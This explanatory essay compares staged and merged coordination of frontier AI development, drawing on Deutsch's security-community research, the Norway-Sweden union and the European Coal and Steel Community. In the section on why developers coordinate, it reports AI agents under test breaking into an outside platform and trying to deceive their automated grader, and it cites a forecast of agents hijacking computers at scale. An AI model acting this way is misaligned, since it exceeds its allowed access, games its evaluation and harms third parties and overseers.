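# Staged or merged coordination of AI development among companies and governments

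## Whether shared norms or a single authority should come first

Companies and governments can begin coordinating the development of artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can stay separate and start with shared norms, regular contact and limited promises, adding stronger obligations later if the early ones hold. Or they can immediately put the work under a single authority that sets the rules. Political scientists have studied a similar choice among states, notably in work on security communities, which are groups of states that dependably expect to settle their disputes without war. For AI, the question became pressing in September 2026, when the heads of rival companies said within days of one another that development had to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI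 and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. All three run frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

An AI company can slow down alone, but it risks losing the market to competitors that don't. It can also ask its rivals to adopt the same safety practices and let outsiders check them, ask a government to impose limits on everyone, or end its separate programme and merge its staff and computers with its competitors'. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a sequence of steps for companies that stay separate. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to its systems and processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments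 would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order.

A government can open talks with a rival country, negotiate a treaty with inspections, or propose to build AI jointly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for preventing misunderstandings during AI incidents, but President Donald Trump ruled out a joint venture because it would give away American secrets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

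In staged coordination, such as Amodei's plan, separate actors first build trust through norms, contact and limited commitments, and take on binding or joint arrangements later, if at all. Merged coordination puts previously separate development under one authority that can bind all participants. Many proposals for AI fit neither description because they would have a government or treaty impose enforceable limits on developers or states that otherwise stay separate. Such limits may come late in a staged process, but a legislature could also enact them at the start.

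### How binding, and how unified

Whether anyone can enforce an arrangement is a different question from how many separate development projects remain once it is in place. Enforceable and unenforceable arrangements can each leave one project or several, and each combination has a real or proposed example.

| | Developers stay separate | Development becomes one project |
|---|---|---|
| **Not binding** | The White House Accord of September 2026 | OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a safer project |
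| **Binding** | Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act | One AGI project under direct government control |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord with Trump, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The EU's AI Act also keeps companies separate, but it requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report on them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of American competition law, credits such provisions with raising the minimum standard of safety practice in a coordinated way. Two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also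 proposed binding legislation, which would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's charter comes close to promising an unenforceable merger. In it, OpenAI promises to drop out of the race and lend its help if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Honouring the pledge would turn two efforts into something like one, but this depends on OpenAI keeping its word, as the charter names no outside authority that could order the company to act.

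*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which a government has merged all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. The paper places this scenario at the extreme end of a range of government control and raises the possibility of a de facto ban on frontier training elsewhere, since the government could monopolise the necessary computing power.

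The distinction matters because people often use arguments for one move to support the other. If voluntary promises are too weak, that is a reason for enforcement, which doesn't require combining any companies. Someone who fears what a single AGI project could do with its power has a reason to oppose unification, but can still support binding safety rules.

### Who could merge, and what they could pool

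Companies could merge with one another, a government could absorb companies, several states could put their AI development under a common authority, or these could be combined. A merger can also be the last stage of a staged plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms. If it progressed satisfactorily, private developers could join it fully, until most or even all of the largest training runs took place inside it. Developers who stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. The paper adds that rising costs were already concentrating development without any decision to merge: in 2024, only four or five of the largest technology companies, and firms with computing partnerships with them, could operate at the frontier.

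*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global development project as a possible condition for ending an international agreement that restricts AI. Such a project would require states to accept a common authority, a much larger concession than a company makes when it joins a national project.

What the participants would share is a separate matter from who they are. Felstead lists activities that competing companies could pool while each keeps its own products:

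- joint safety tests, including attempts to break one another's models
- reports of incidents and near misses
- methods for making models behave as intended
- computing power for safety work
- models that companies build together for use in safety testing
- technical standards
- an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold

Most of this list concerns safety research. A joint pause restricts development itself, but each company still keeps its own models and staff.

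Governments have a similar range of options. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new international bodies, sorts them by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. Only joint research could involve merged development, and it doesn't have to. Governments can also choose which kinds of oversight to pool. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* finds a strong case for international coordination of model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of computing providers, and checks on where content came from. It finds a weaker or mixed case for data privacy, chip distribution, and reducing bias. Its criteria are whether harm crosses borders,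 whether developers could escape rules by moving, whether some countries lack the capacity to govern AI, and whether systems need common standards to work together.

### Why developers would coordinate at all

The basic argument is that competition can lead companies to test their models less than they would like. Suppose a company wants to spend another three months testing a model. If it waits and its rival does not, the rival may win the customers and investors and train the next model sooner. The rival reasons the same way, so both cut the testing short, though each might have preferred that both wait. Felstead, drawing on a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, treats this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each believes that defecting serves its own interest. If each side would prefer mutual restraint and races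 only because it expects the other to race, the problem is a trust dilemma, and reassurance can help more.

Competition can also encourage safety. Felstead grants that companies may profit from safety if customers demand it or if they fear costly regulation. Amodei goes further and has built Anthropic's strategy on a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract recruits and customers and so force others to copy them. He maintains that this works, but he concluded in 2026 that it was not enough by itself and that the whole industry had to slow its progress. This is fairly strong testimony because he has perhaps the most invested in the opposite view, though his company might also gain from the limits he proposes.

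The other reason to coordinate is that one developer's failure can harm people who had no part in it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on tasks that involved exploiting software vulnerabilities. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that the company's AI agents communicated through a shared software repository, broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where they expected to find answers, and then tried to deceive the automated grader. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable system. He estimated in September that within six to twelve months such a group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, but the incident already shows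 that a company's own caution cannot protect it or anyone else from another developer's failure.

### The case for each order

Staging requires little trust at the outset. A company can admit outside evaluators without trusting its rivals. The evaluators then let those rivals check that the company is keeping its commitments, which gives them some grounds for trust. Governments can also start small. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement between the United States and its adversaries is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on models that build their own successors harder still. The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 fit this pattern, since two governments that would not develop AI together still set up a way to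 talk about incidents. It is harder to say whether small steps like these lead to larger ones.

Shared norms could plausibly lead to stricter regimes. According to *International AI Institutions*, institutions that build political consensus can help states begin negotiating such regimes, and can set informal standards in the meantime if those negotiations stall.

Staged arrangements are also easier to correct. Participants can rewrite an audit standard that misses important failures, and as long as several developers exist, a flaw in one company's safety methods won't necessarily affect the others. A merged project loses some of that protection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a project without sufficient caution and security could damage national security more than the existing arrangement does. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from Forethought,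 a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively argues against centralising because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall balance very unclear.

The first argument for merging is that it removes the pressure to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes developers who want to slow down, or say they do, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A single project has no rival members, so its managers can move people and computers from capability research to safety without losing ground to a competitor. Merging may also be the only approach that is fast enough. Critics of a scientific panel for AI point out that the usual model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, came after almost two decades of multilateral assessments. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is even roughly right, trust built at that pace will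 come far too late.

But a merger is fast only once it exists. The same paper that argues for a global project concedes that creating one might take unprecedented coordination among states, and that the project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. A merger also ends the race only among those who join. If American and allied companies combined, China might speed up or try to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. Pausing at the crucial time might also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China.

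Binding rules could achieve some of the same results. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it reaches companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. If inspectors can confirm that every developer is observing a speed limit, each can slow down without being overtaken, and none has to merge. It seems to follow from the two arguments that the added drawbacks of a merger are justified mainly where such checks fail or where governments cannot put them in place soon enough. If so, the choice of order depends more on whether compliance can be verified than on how much the parties trust each other.

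### Why companies are not small states

Most of the historical evidence on staging and merging comes from states, which join a common authority by consent or under force. Ordinarily, no higher government can order two states to combine. But companies are subject to governments that can regulate them, buy them, take them over or shut them down, so they may not need to trust one another to merge.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates the reach and limits of this power. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, and the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, but days later he designated the company a supply chain risk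 instead. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In a separate case on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and defence contract work (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Courts can slow a government down, but a company has far less room to refuse its demands than a sovereign state would.

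A government could also gain control through ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill under which the United States would take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies, along with voting shares and equal representation on their boards, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation more often begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes, and rarely with seizure. Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

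The law can also hinder coordination. Two states need no regulator's permission to coordinate, but competing companies that agree to limit output or share sensitive information may break antitrust law. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even where that fear has no sound legal basis. But Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The American Conservative raised the concern behind antitrust law when it attacked Amodei's plan as a cartel that would burden new companies with costs only large incumbents could bear.

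Evidence from states therefore applies most directly to AI coordination between the American and Chinese governments, since neither can compel the other and any common authority would need the consent of both. It is a weaker guide to coordination among American companies, because Congress could impose common rules, or even a common owner, on firms that had never learned to trust each other, though it could not do so for developers in China.

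## What Karl Deutsch found about merged and separate states

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues published *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, a study of how groups of people had stopped fighting wars with one another. They wanted to know whether the countries around the North Atlantic could do the same. Their best-known finding is that states with separate governments reached and kept a dependable peace more easily than states that merged. Although the study was about war, it is probably the closest political science has come to testing staged against merged coordination.

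The book grew out of a research centre at Princeton University, where Deutsch spent 1953 and 1954. There he combined an interdisciplinary group's findings with his own ideas, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*. One of his co-authors, Richard Van Wagenen, had already proposed the concept of a security community, as Adler and Barnett note in *Security Communities* (1998), which revived the concept.

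Deutsch's team called the members of a security community integrated. They used "amalgamation" for the formal merger of independent units under a common government. The United States and Canada are integrated but have never amalgamated, while a country in civil war has a common government without the assurance of peace. A security community is amalgamated if its members have merged and pluralistic if they have kept separate governments.

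The political scientist Ernst Haas, who was developing his own theory of integration, neofunctionalism, reviewed the book a year later. Haas (1958), in *Persistent Themes in Atlantic and European Unity*, lists ten historical cases:

- the United States, 1789 to 1877
- England and Scotland, until 1707
- England and Ireland, until 1921
- England and Wales, from the late Middle Ages
- the unification of England itself in the Middle Ages
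- German unification, until 1871
- Italian unification, until 1860
- Swiss unification, from the thirteenth century to 1848
- the Habsburg monarchy, from the sixteenth century to 1918
- Norway and Sweden, 1814 to 1907

All ten cases concern peoples who gained, kept or lost a common government. Evidence about separate states therefore had to come from the years before a union or after it ended, and from other pairs of countries, such as the United States and Canada. The team used the cases to look for the conditions under which communities formed, then asked how far the North Atlantic countries met those conditions.

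Deutsch also measured trade, migration, tourism and educational exchange. If these grew faster between two societies than within them, he took it as a sign that a wider community might be forming. He was drawing on a theory that communication holds groups together. People who deal with one another often learn to predict one another's behaviour, and may come to think of themselves as "we".

### The conditions for each kind of community

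In *Considering the Possibility of Abolishing War*, Bewick (2010) quotes the study's three conditions for a pluralistic community. The members' main political values must be compatible. Their governments must be able to respond to each other's needs, messages and actions quickly, adequately and without violence. The members must also be able to predict each other's behaviour. Values had the most effect when people had built them into institutions and political habits.

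A merger needs a good deal more. The longer list includes:

- compatible main values and a distinctive way of life
- strong political and administrative capacity
- communication that reaches across regions and social classes
- many kinds of exchange, roughly in balance
- people who can move between regions and between classes
- a political elite that opens itself to new groups
- some exchange of roles, so that the same group is not always in the minority

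The politically active part of the population must also accept the common institutions, stay loyal to them, and run them with attention to the needs of every member.

The book describes pluralistic communities as "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve" than amalgamated ones. Part of this follows from the definitions, since both kinds have to avoid war but merged states also have to run a government together. The result could still have gone the other way, because sharing one army and one set of courts might have made peace so much easier that merging was worth the extra trouble. Adler and Barnett write that Deutsch's team stumbled on pluralistic communities while searching for general laws about integration and peace, and found them the more promising way to eliminate war over large areas.

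### Norway and Sweden

Norway and Sweden, Deutsch's most famous example, are especially useful here because they tried both merger and separation. Their union began in 1814, when Denmark lost Norway, which it had held for 434 years, and the great powers authorised Sweden to take it. Before Sweden took control, Norwegian leaders called an assembly, adopted a constitution and established a sovereign kingdom. The Swedish king then invaded but soon accepted a ceasefire, as Berg (2009) recounts in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border*. Norway kept its border and an adapted version of its constitution, and its parliament elected him king.

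The two countries therefore shared a king without fully merging. Norway had its own parliament and, after the death of the last Swedish governor, sole command of its army. The Swedish kings hoped to create a single state covering the whole peninsula, but Norwegians resisted. When the king ordered a map of Scandinavia, cartographers from each country wanted the central meridian to run through their own territory, and they never produced it. The countries also had a customs union, which ended in 1896, nine years before the political union did.

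In 1905 Norway declared its independence without Swedish consent. Some in Sweden threatened force, but the main political forces in both countries opposed a war, and Sweden recognised the secession after a couple of months of negotiation, according to Wiberg (2004), in *Nordic Peace*. The river Klarälven rises in Norway and flows into Sweden, where farming, logging and hydropower depended on it, so an independent Norway could have done Sweden serious harm by altering it. Sweden demanded a binding guarantee that Norway would not alter the rivers that crossed the border, and the Norwegians agreed because they doubted that Sweden would otherwise accept a peaceful separation.

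Wiberg counts sixty wars within the Nordic states, between them or with their neighbours during the five centuries that ended with Napoleon's defeat. In the twentieth century the Nordic states never came close to war with one another, despite disputes over territory and secession, which often lead to war elsewhere. Sweden and Finland took their quarrel over the Åland Islands to the League of Nations, and Denmark and Norway let an international court decide who owned eastern Greenland. The losing side accepted the outcome both times. These states let outside bodies bind them on particular questions while remaining separate, so their peace owes something to binding rules as well as to shared norms.

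Deutsch dated the change to the years after 1905, when Norway demolished its border fortresses. Berg argues that this is more than eighty years too late. The governor, a Swedish official appointed by the king, closed or demolished a number of fortresses in the first ten years of the union, and by the early 1820s the border had no effective fortifications. The forts that Norway demolished after 1905 were insignificant ones it had built from 1901 onward.

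If Berg is right, the union brought about some of what Deutsch attributed to separation. It disarmed the border, partly because a Swedish governor had good reason to close forts that faced Sweden. But it did not prevent all use of force, since the Swedish army entered Norway in 1821 to extract concessions from the Norwegian parliament.

Mutual trust seems to have come well after the peace. Norway and Sweden exchanged military threats over a lobster ground called the Pig Skerries, and settled the dispute only through international arbitration in 1909. In 1922 a British ambassador wrote that the Scandinavian peoples still disliked and distrusted each other. *1905 and All That*, a paper that asks whether Quebec could leave Canada as Norway left Sweden, also questions how peaceful Norway's separation was.

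The case supports Deutsch because peace survived the end of the merger. It is weaker evidence that the two countries should never have merged, because nobody knows whether they would have disarmed their border without a union.

### The United States before the Civil War

Deutsch's team studied the United States from 1789, when its federal government began work, to 1877, when Reconstruction of the defeated South ended. Americans had much that Norwegians and Swedes lacked, including an elected national government and a large common market. Even so, eleven southern states declared in 1860 and 1861 that they had left the country, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. By Deutsch's definition, the states had amalgamated without becoming a security community, because their people could not count on settling the dispute over slavery peacefully.

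The common government may have made that dispute more dangerous. Whoever controlled Congress and the presidency could influence whether slavery spread into new territories, so each side had a lot to lose if the other won an election. But the case does not show that separate northern and southern countries would have stayed at peace. They would still have disagreed about slavery, so they would have failed the first condition for a pluralistic community.

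Comparing the secession of the Southern states in 1861 with Norway's separation from Sweden in 1905 suggests that a deeper merger can make a breakdown more destructive. Norway had kept its own constitution, parliament and army within the union. The American states had merged much further, and their Constitution provided no procedure for leaving. But two cases cannot establish the point, and the American merger eventually succeeded. The Union won the war, and Deutsch used the United States as an example of an amalgamated security community.

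### How contact is supposed to produce trust

Deutsch said little about how contact turns into trust. He measured the volume of trade and travel, but Adler and Barnett object that he neglected the social relations behind these exchanges, along with the politicians, business leaders and international organisations. Their revision deals only with pluralistic communities and divides the growth of such communities into three phases.

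In the nascent phase, governments have a reason to cooperate, such as a common enemy, a chance to trade or a change in technology, but they are not trying to build a community. Because they do not yet trust each other, they often set up organisations that can check whether each side keeps its promises. These organisations can also set rules and impose penalties.

In the ascendant phase, contacts multiply and governments become less afraid of one another. They may share intelligence and buy weapons assuming they will defend themselves together. The organisations they set up to monitor each other become less important, and some disappear.

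In the mature phase, people across the region share an identity and find it hard to imagine a war among themselves. Members do not fortify their borders against each other, and their military planners no longer count fellow members as possible enemies. Adler and Barnett distinguish two versions of this phase. In a loosely coupled community, members only restrain themselves. In a tightly coupled one, they also come to each other's aid, often combine some of their forces, and share some authority through common institutions.

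Adler and Barnett place even a tightly coupled security community somewhere between a sovereign state and a centralised regional government, and they suggest that such communities may last without amalgamating. Their phases thus describe staged coordination that need never end in a merger. Binding rules can help at the start, but Adler and Barnett doubt that such rules can hold a mature community together. In their view, a community that depends heavily on enforcement is probably not a security community.

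Adler and Barnett define trust as believing in the other side despite uncertainty about what it will do. They argue that contact builds trust gradually. Officials who meet regularly tell each other what they want and how they understand the situation, and monitoring gives each side evidence of whether the other keeps its word. The officials also begin to adopt one another's ideas about what counts as a threat or as acceptable conduct, which Adler and Barnett call social learning. As each side comes to expect the other to act on these ideas, it can become less guarded, which makes further contact easier. A powerful state can help by offering leadership, protection and material benefits, or by being successful enough that others want to join.

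Adler and Barnett present these phases as a model and allow for other routes. They also expect early decisions to persist, because people get used to them, benefit from them and find them increasingly hard to change. If that is true of AI, the choice between staged and merged coordination matters more, because whichever arrangement comes first may be difficult to replace. The arrangement could still break down, since Adler and Barnett warn that the social processes that build a security community can also destroy it, above all when members lose trust in one another.

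### Did contact cause the peace?

Peaceful neighbours usually have a lot of contact, but this could be because peace makes contact easier. The history of the United States and Canada gives some support to this. Sean Shore, in a chapter of Adler and Barnett's book, finds that the two countries demilitarised their border because of geopolitical developments and power politics. A shared identity developed only afterwards, helped by the popular story of the world's longest unfortified border. It is also uncertain when this peace began. Deutsch dated it to 1819, but Berg points out that a British-American quarrel over an island in the Pacific Northwest led to the deployment of infantry and a battleship in 1859.

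Nordic trade followed a similar pattern. For a long time each country did only about 10 per cent of its trade with the other Nordic countries. The share rose to between 20 and 25 per cent, but Wiberg shows that the growth began after the community existed, so it cannot explain how the peace started.

Wiberg nevertheless thinks Deutsch was right about communication more broadly. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes could understand one another's languages with some effort, they shared a Protestant culture, and many had lived in a neighbouring country. Early in the nineteenth century, teachers and students began a movement for Scandinavian reconciliation, which later spread to the middle classes, trade unions, churches and peace societies. Wiberg counts this movement among the reasons the secession of 1905 did not lead to fighting. In this case, contact among citizens preceded cooperation among governments.

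Contact of that kind does not always lead governments to trust each other. Barnett and F. Gregory Gause studied the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies with similar political systems and a common security agenda. Travel and exchange among their societies increased and a regional identity began to form, but the rulers' suspicion of each other kept blocking closer cooperation. Formal institutions do not always help either. Guadalupe Gonzalez and Stephan Haggard found that the United States and Mexico had less conflict when they shared fewer of them. These cases suggest that contact can make peace more durable but is unlikely to create it where governments have strong reasons to remain suspicious.

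The cases are another weakness. All ten came from Europe and North America, and with about a dozen possible conditions, it would have been very hard to tell from so few cases which conditions mattered. The team did include failures, such as the Habsburg monarchy and the union of England and Ireland, so it cannot have found its conditions merely by listing what successful countries had in common.

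Later researchers tested the theory elsewhere, with mixed results. Michael Haas compared successful and unsuccessful regional organisations in Asia and the Pacific and found that compatibility of values was the main one of Deutsch's twelve variables to have a statistically significant effect. In a 2007 study, Andrej Tusicisny concluded that researchers had overestimated the importance of liberal values and general trust. The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had gone three decades without fighting one another by the time Adler and Barnett published their book, though many were not liberal democracies. Amitav Acharya, who wrote the chapter on them, thought they had laid solid foundations for a security community but had not yet become one.

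Power alone, without trust, may also explain the peace. After 1945 the United States protected Western Europe against the Soviet Union, and its troops and nuclear weapons gave its allies little reason or opportunity to fight among themselves. Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power, argue that alliances, dominant states and deterrence can prevent war only for a time. The realist Stephen Walt calls shared identity "a weak reed" on which to rest a forecast, because people can change their loyalties quickly.

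Adler and Barnett reply that whether a weapon causes alarm depends on which country has it. Democracies with nuclear weapons do not feel threatened by one another's arsenals but worry a great deal about an Iranian one. Military capability alone cannot explain the difference, which they attribute to years of experience that have taught these states which countries to regard as friends. This is a fair point against a pure deterrence theory, but it is weaker against the argument about American dominance, because Adler and Barnett give powerful states a central part in their own theory. If a community forms around a dominant state, it is hard to say how much of the peace comes from trust and how much from that state's protection.

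The Nordic case is more helpful here. Norway and Sweden separated peacefully in 1905, forty years before anyone had nuclear weapons. Wiberg adds that the Nordic countries had no dominant state at their centre and no common enemy before the Cold War, and that their attempts at a joint defence union all failed. He grants that Britain made clear in 1905 that it would disapprove of a war, so great powers had some influence. But he concludes that the parts of Deutsch's theory about ideas and communication fit the Nordic countries much better than the parts about power. He prefers to call them a "peace community", and suspects they may be different in kind from the standard examples.

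### Which conditions AI developers meet

None of these scholars was writing about AI, and companies do not wage war on each other. Applying Deutsch's conditions to AI therefore means asking whether developers could come to depend on one another's restraint. On that reading, the American companies are in a better position to meet those conditions than the American and Chinese governments are.

| Condition for separate actors | Leading American AI companies | The United States and China |
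|---|---|---|
| Compatible main values | Partly met: several company heads agree that development must slow down, but they compete for the same customers and investors | Mostly unmet: their political systems differ sharply, though both have an interest in avoiding accidents |
| Quick and adequate responses to each other | Partly met: they can talk easily, but fear of antitrust cases may deter them | Barely met: they announced a dialogue and an incident channel only in September 2026 |
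| Predictable behaviour | Mostly unmet unless outsiders can inspect their work | Mostly unmet, for the same reason |

The companies also meet some of the conditions for a merger. They work in the same country and language, and researchers move between them. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. But the companies lack a common institution that their staff and investors would support. Congress could impose a merger without that support, but Deutsch's list suggests that the merged project would still need people's loyalty to keep working well.

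The United States and China are far from meeting the conditions for a merger. Bewick argues that only democracies are likely to form a security community at all, which would rule out even the pluralistic kind. Southeast Asia's record gives some reason to doubt this. The nascent phase also requires much less than a mature community does. Two governments can begin with a common interest and some way of checking on each other, without similar values or affection.

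The theory is probably most useful for AI in this early phase. Organisations that verify promises before trust exists are much like the embedded evaluators Amodei wants companies to admit. The next phase fits less well. Adler and Barnett expect monitoring to matter less as trust grows, but even AI developers who trusted each other completely would still have reason to keep the inspectors. Rivals can learn something about a company's intentions from its good record, but its next model may have dangerous abilities that the last one lacked. A well-meaning developer can also lose control of its system, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

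The study also addressed a different problem from AI coordination. Deutsch asked why some states had stopped expecting war, and states can reach that point without giving anyone joint control over a technology. The Nordic Council and the Nordic Council of Ministers, for instance, still cannot bind their member states. In the 1960s, France left NATO's integrated military command and insisted on having its own nuclear force. According to Adler and Barnett, its allies did not see this as a military threat to their survival. In Deutsch's terms, the community had passed a difficult test, but the allies' confidence in France gave them no say over how many weapons it built. The American and Chinese governments could likewise become certain that neither would attack the other and still keep racing to build more powerful AI.

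## Coal, defence and atomic energy in Western Europe, 1950 to 1957

France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a joint authority before they had much reason to trust each other, which makes their case the main historical challenge to the idea that trust has to come first. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed the arrangement on 9 May 1950, five years after Germany's surrender. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them in signing a treaty in April 1951, and a common market for coal opened in February 1953. The six governments also tried to merge their armies, but the French parliament blocked the plan in 1954. In 1957 they founded a community for atomic energy, but they never merged their nuclear programmes.

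Distrust of Germany was a large part of the motive for the first community, the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC). After the war the Allies controlled German heavy industry through the International Ruhr Authority, but by 1949 the United States clearly intended to restore a largely sovereign Germany. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, explain that Schuman wanted to keep Germany from regaining sole control of its industry, which it could have used to deny its neighbours coal and steel or to arm for another war. Poelmans, in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries Under the ECSC*, says the main aim was to keep West German coal and steel from ever returning to their prewar capacity.

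France also had economic reasons. Jean Monnet, the French planning official who designed the scheme, had been thinking since the war about merging Western Europe's heavy industries. According to *The Schuman plan from today's perspective* (Schlie, 2020), the plan was meant to serve French interests and to prepare for wider economic mergers. West Germany could exchange controls the victors had imposed on it for rules that would bind France too.

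### What the High Authority could decide

The High Authority, the Community's executive, had nine members, with no more than two from any one country. They decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from any government. The High Authority needed the consent of the Council, which had one minister from each member state, to use some of its powers. The table draws on CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), an English text from a Luxembourg archive of European integration.

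| What the High Authority could do | Consent it needed from the Council |
|---|---|
| Demand information from companies and fine those that gave false answers | None |
| Prohibit cartels, and approve or refuse company mergers | None |
| Fix maximum or minimum prices | None, but it had to consult the Council |
| Tax coal and steel production | None up to 1 per cent of value, two-thirds above that |
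| Impose production quotas in a "manifest crisis" | A majority that included a large producer |
| Penalise a member state | Two-thirds |

Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority before a Court of seven judges. The Court could annul a decision that broke the treaty, but it could not normally replace the Authority's reading of the economic facts with its own. An Assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss all nine members of the Authority together by a two-thirds vote. Monnet had wanted the Authority to be more independent, but the Dutch insisted on a Council to control it.

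When a state disobeyed, the High Authority would first hear the government's side, then declare it in breach and set a deadline. The government could appeal to the Court. If it lost and still did nothing, the Authority could, with the Council's consent, withhold money it owed that state or let the other members retaliate with trade measures that the treaty otherwise banned. If that failed, the matter went back to the Council. The Authority's inspectors had the same rights as national tax officials, but the Authority relied on national authorities to collect its fines. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no clause for leaving.

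The treaty left the ownership of mines and steelworks untouched. Companies went on competing under binding rules and needed permission to combine. The governments, which had each regulated their own industry, merged part of that job under a common regulator. People who cite the Community as a precedent for merging AI development therefore need to specify whether they mean merging companies or merging government regulation.

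### How well governments kept the rules

Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". France controlled domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty, Italy's exemptions outlasted the five years it had negotiated, and Germany stalled on breaking up its industrial groups until the effort lapsed. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most companies were ignoring its rules on published prices. It then let them deviate from those prices by up to 2.5 per cent, but French and Italian steel producers objected, and the Court ruled that this allowance broke the treaty.

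Enforcement sometimes worked, but slowly. In 1956 a Dutch coal association challenged a bonus for German miners that gave German coal an advantage. The Court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964.

The High Authority faced a larger test in 1959, when Europe had too much coal and prices were falling. It asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have let the Authority set production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but Germany, France and Italy refused. With the vote split three to three, the proposal could pass only if two of its supporters each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, and the two largest producers, Germany and France, both opposed it.

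The governments did not agree to declare a manifest crisis until 1981, this time over steel, after years of expensive national rescues had failed. The resulting quotas covered about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons for the change, including agreement that Europe had to close plants permanently and the chance to let Brussels officials take the blame. They add that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so governments could grant large powers without fearing that they would last. Even then, many governments kept subsidising their own companies.

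The Community was designed for a shortage that soon ended, partly because American coal became cheap and plentiful. The historian John Gillingham, quoted by Alter and Steinberg, considers its economic effects slight. But he also credits the Schuman Plan with ending the contest to dominate heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent. Alter and Steinberg agree that reassurance about Germany mattered. They suggest that the Authority's weakness may even have helped, because governments saw they could join a common institution without losing control.

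### The army that France proposed and then rejected

The Defence Community also began with fear of Germany, but also of the Soviet Union. The Soviets had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and war broke out in Korea in June 1950. The United States wanted West Germany to rearm. *An Uncommon Community* (Dwan, 1996), a thesis on French policy, describes France's October 1950 proposal for a European army as a response to this pressure, modelled on the coal and steel plan. West Germans would serve in it, but West Germany would have no separate army.

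The six governments signed the treaty in May 1952. It went much further than the coal and steel treaty. According to the translation in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), members could keep national forces only for limited purposes, such as defending overseas territories, carrying out United Nations missions and guarding the head of state. All other troops would wear a common uniform and be paid from a common budget. Each infantry formation, of up to 13,000 soldiers in peacetime, would come from a single country, but the army corps above it would normally combine several nationalities under a mixed staff.

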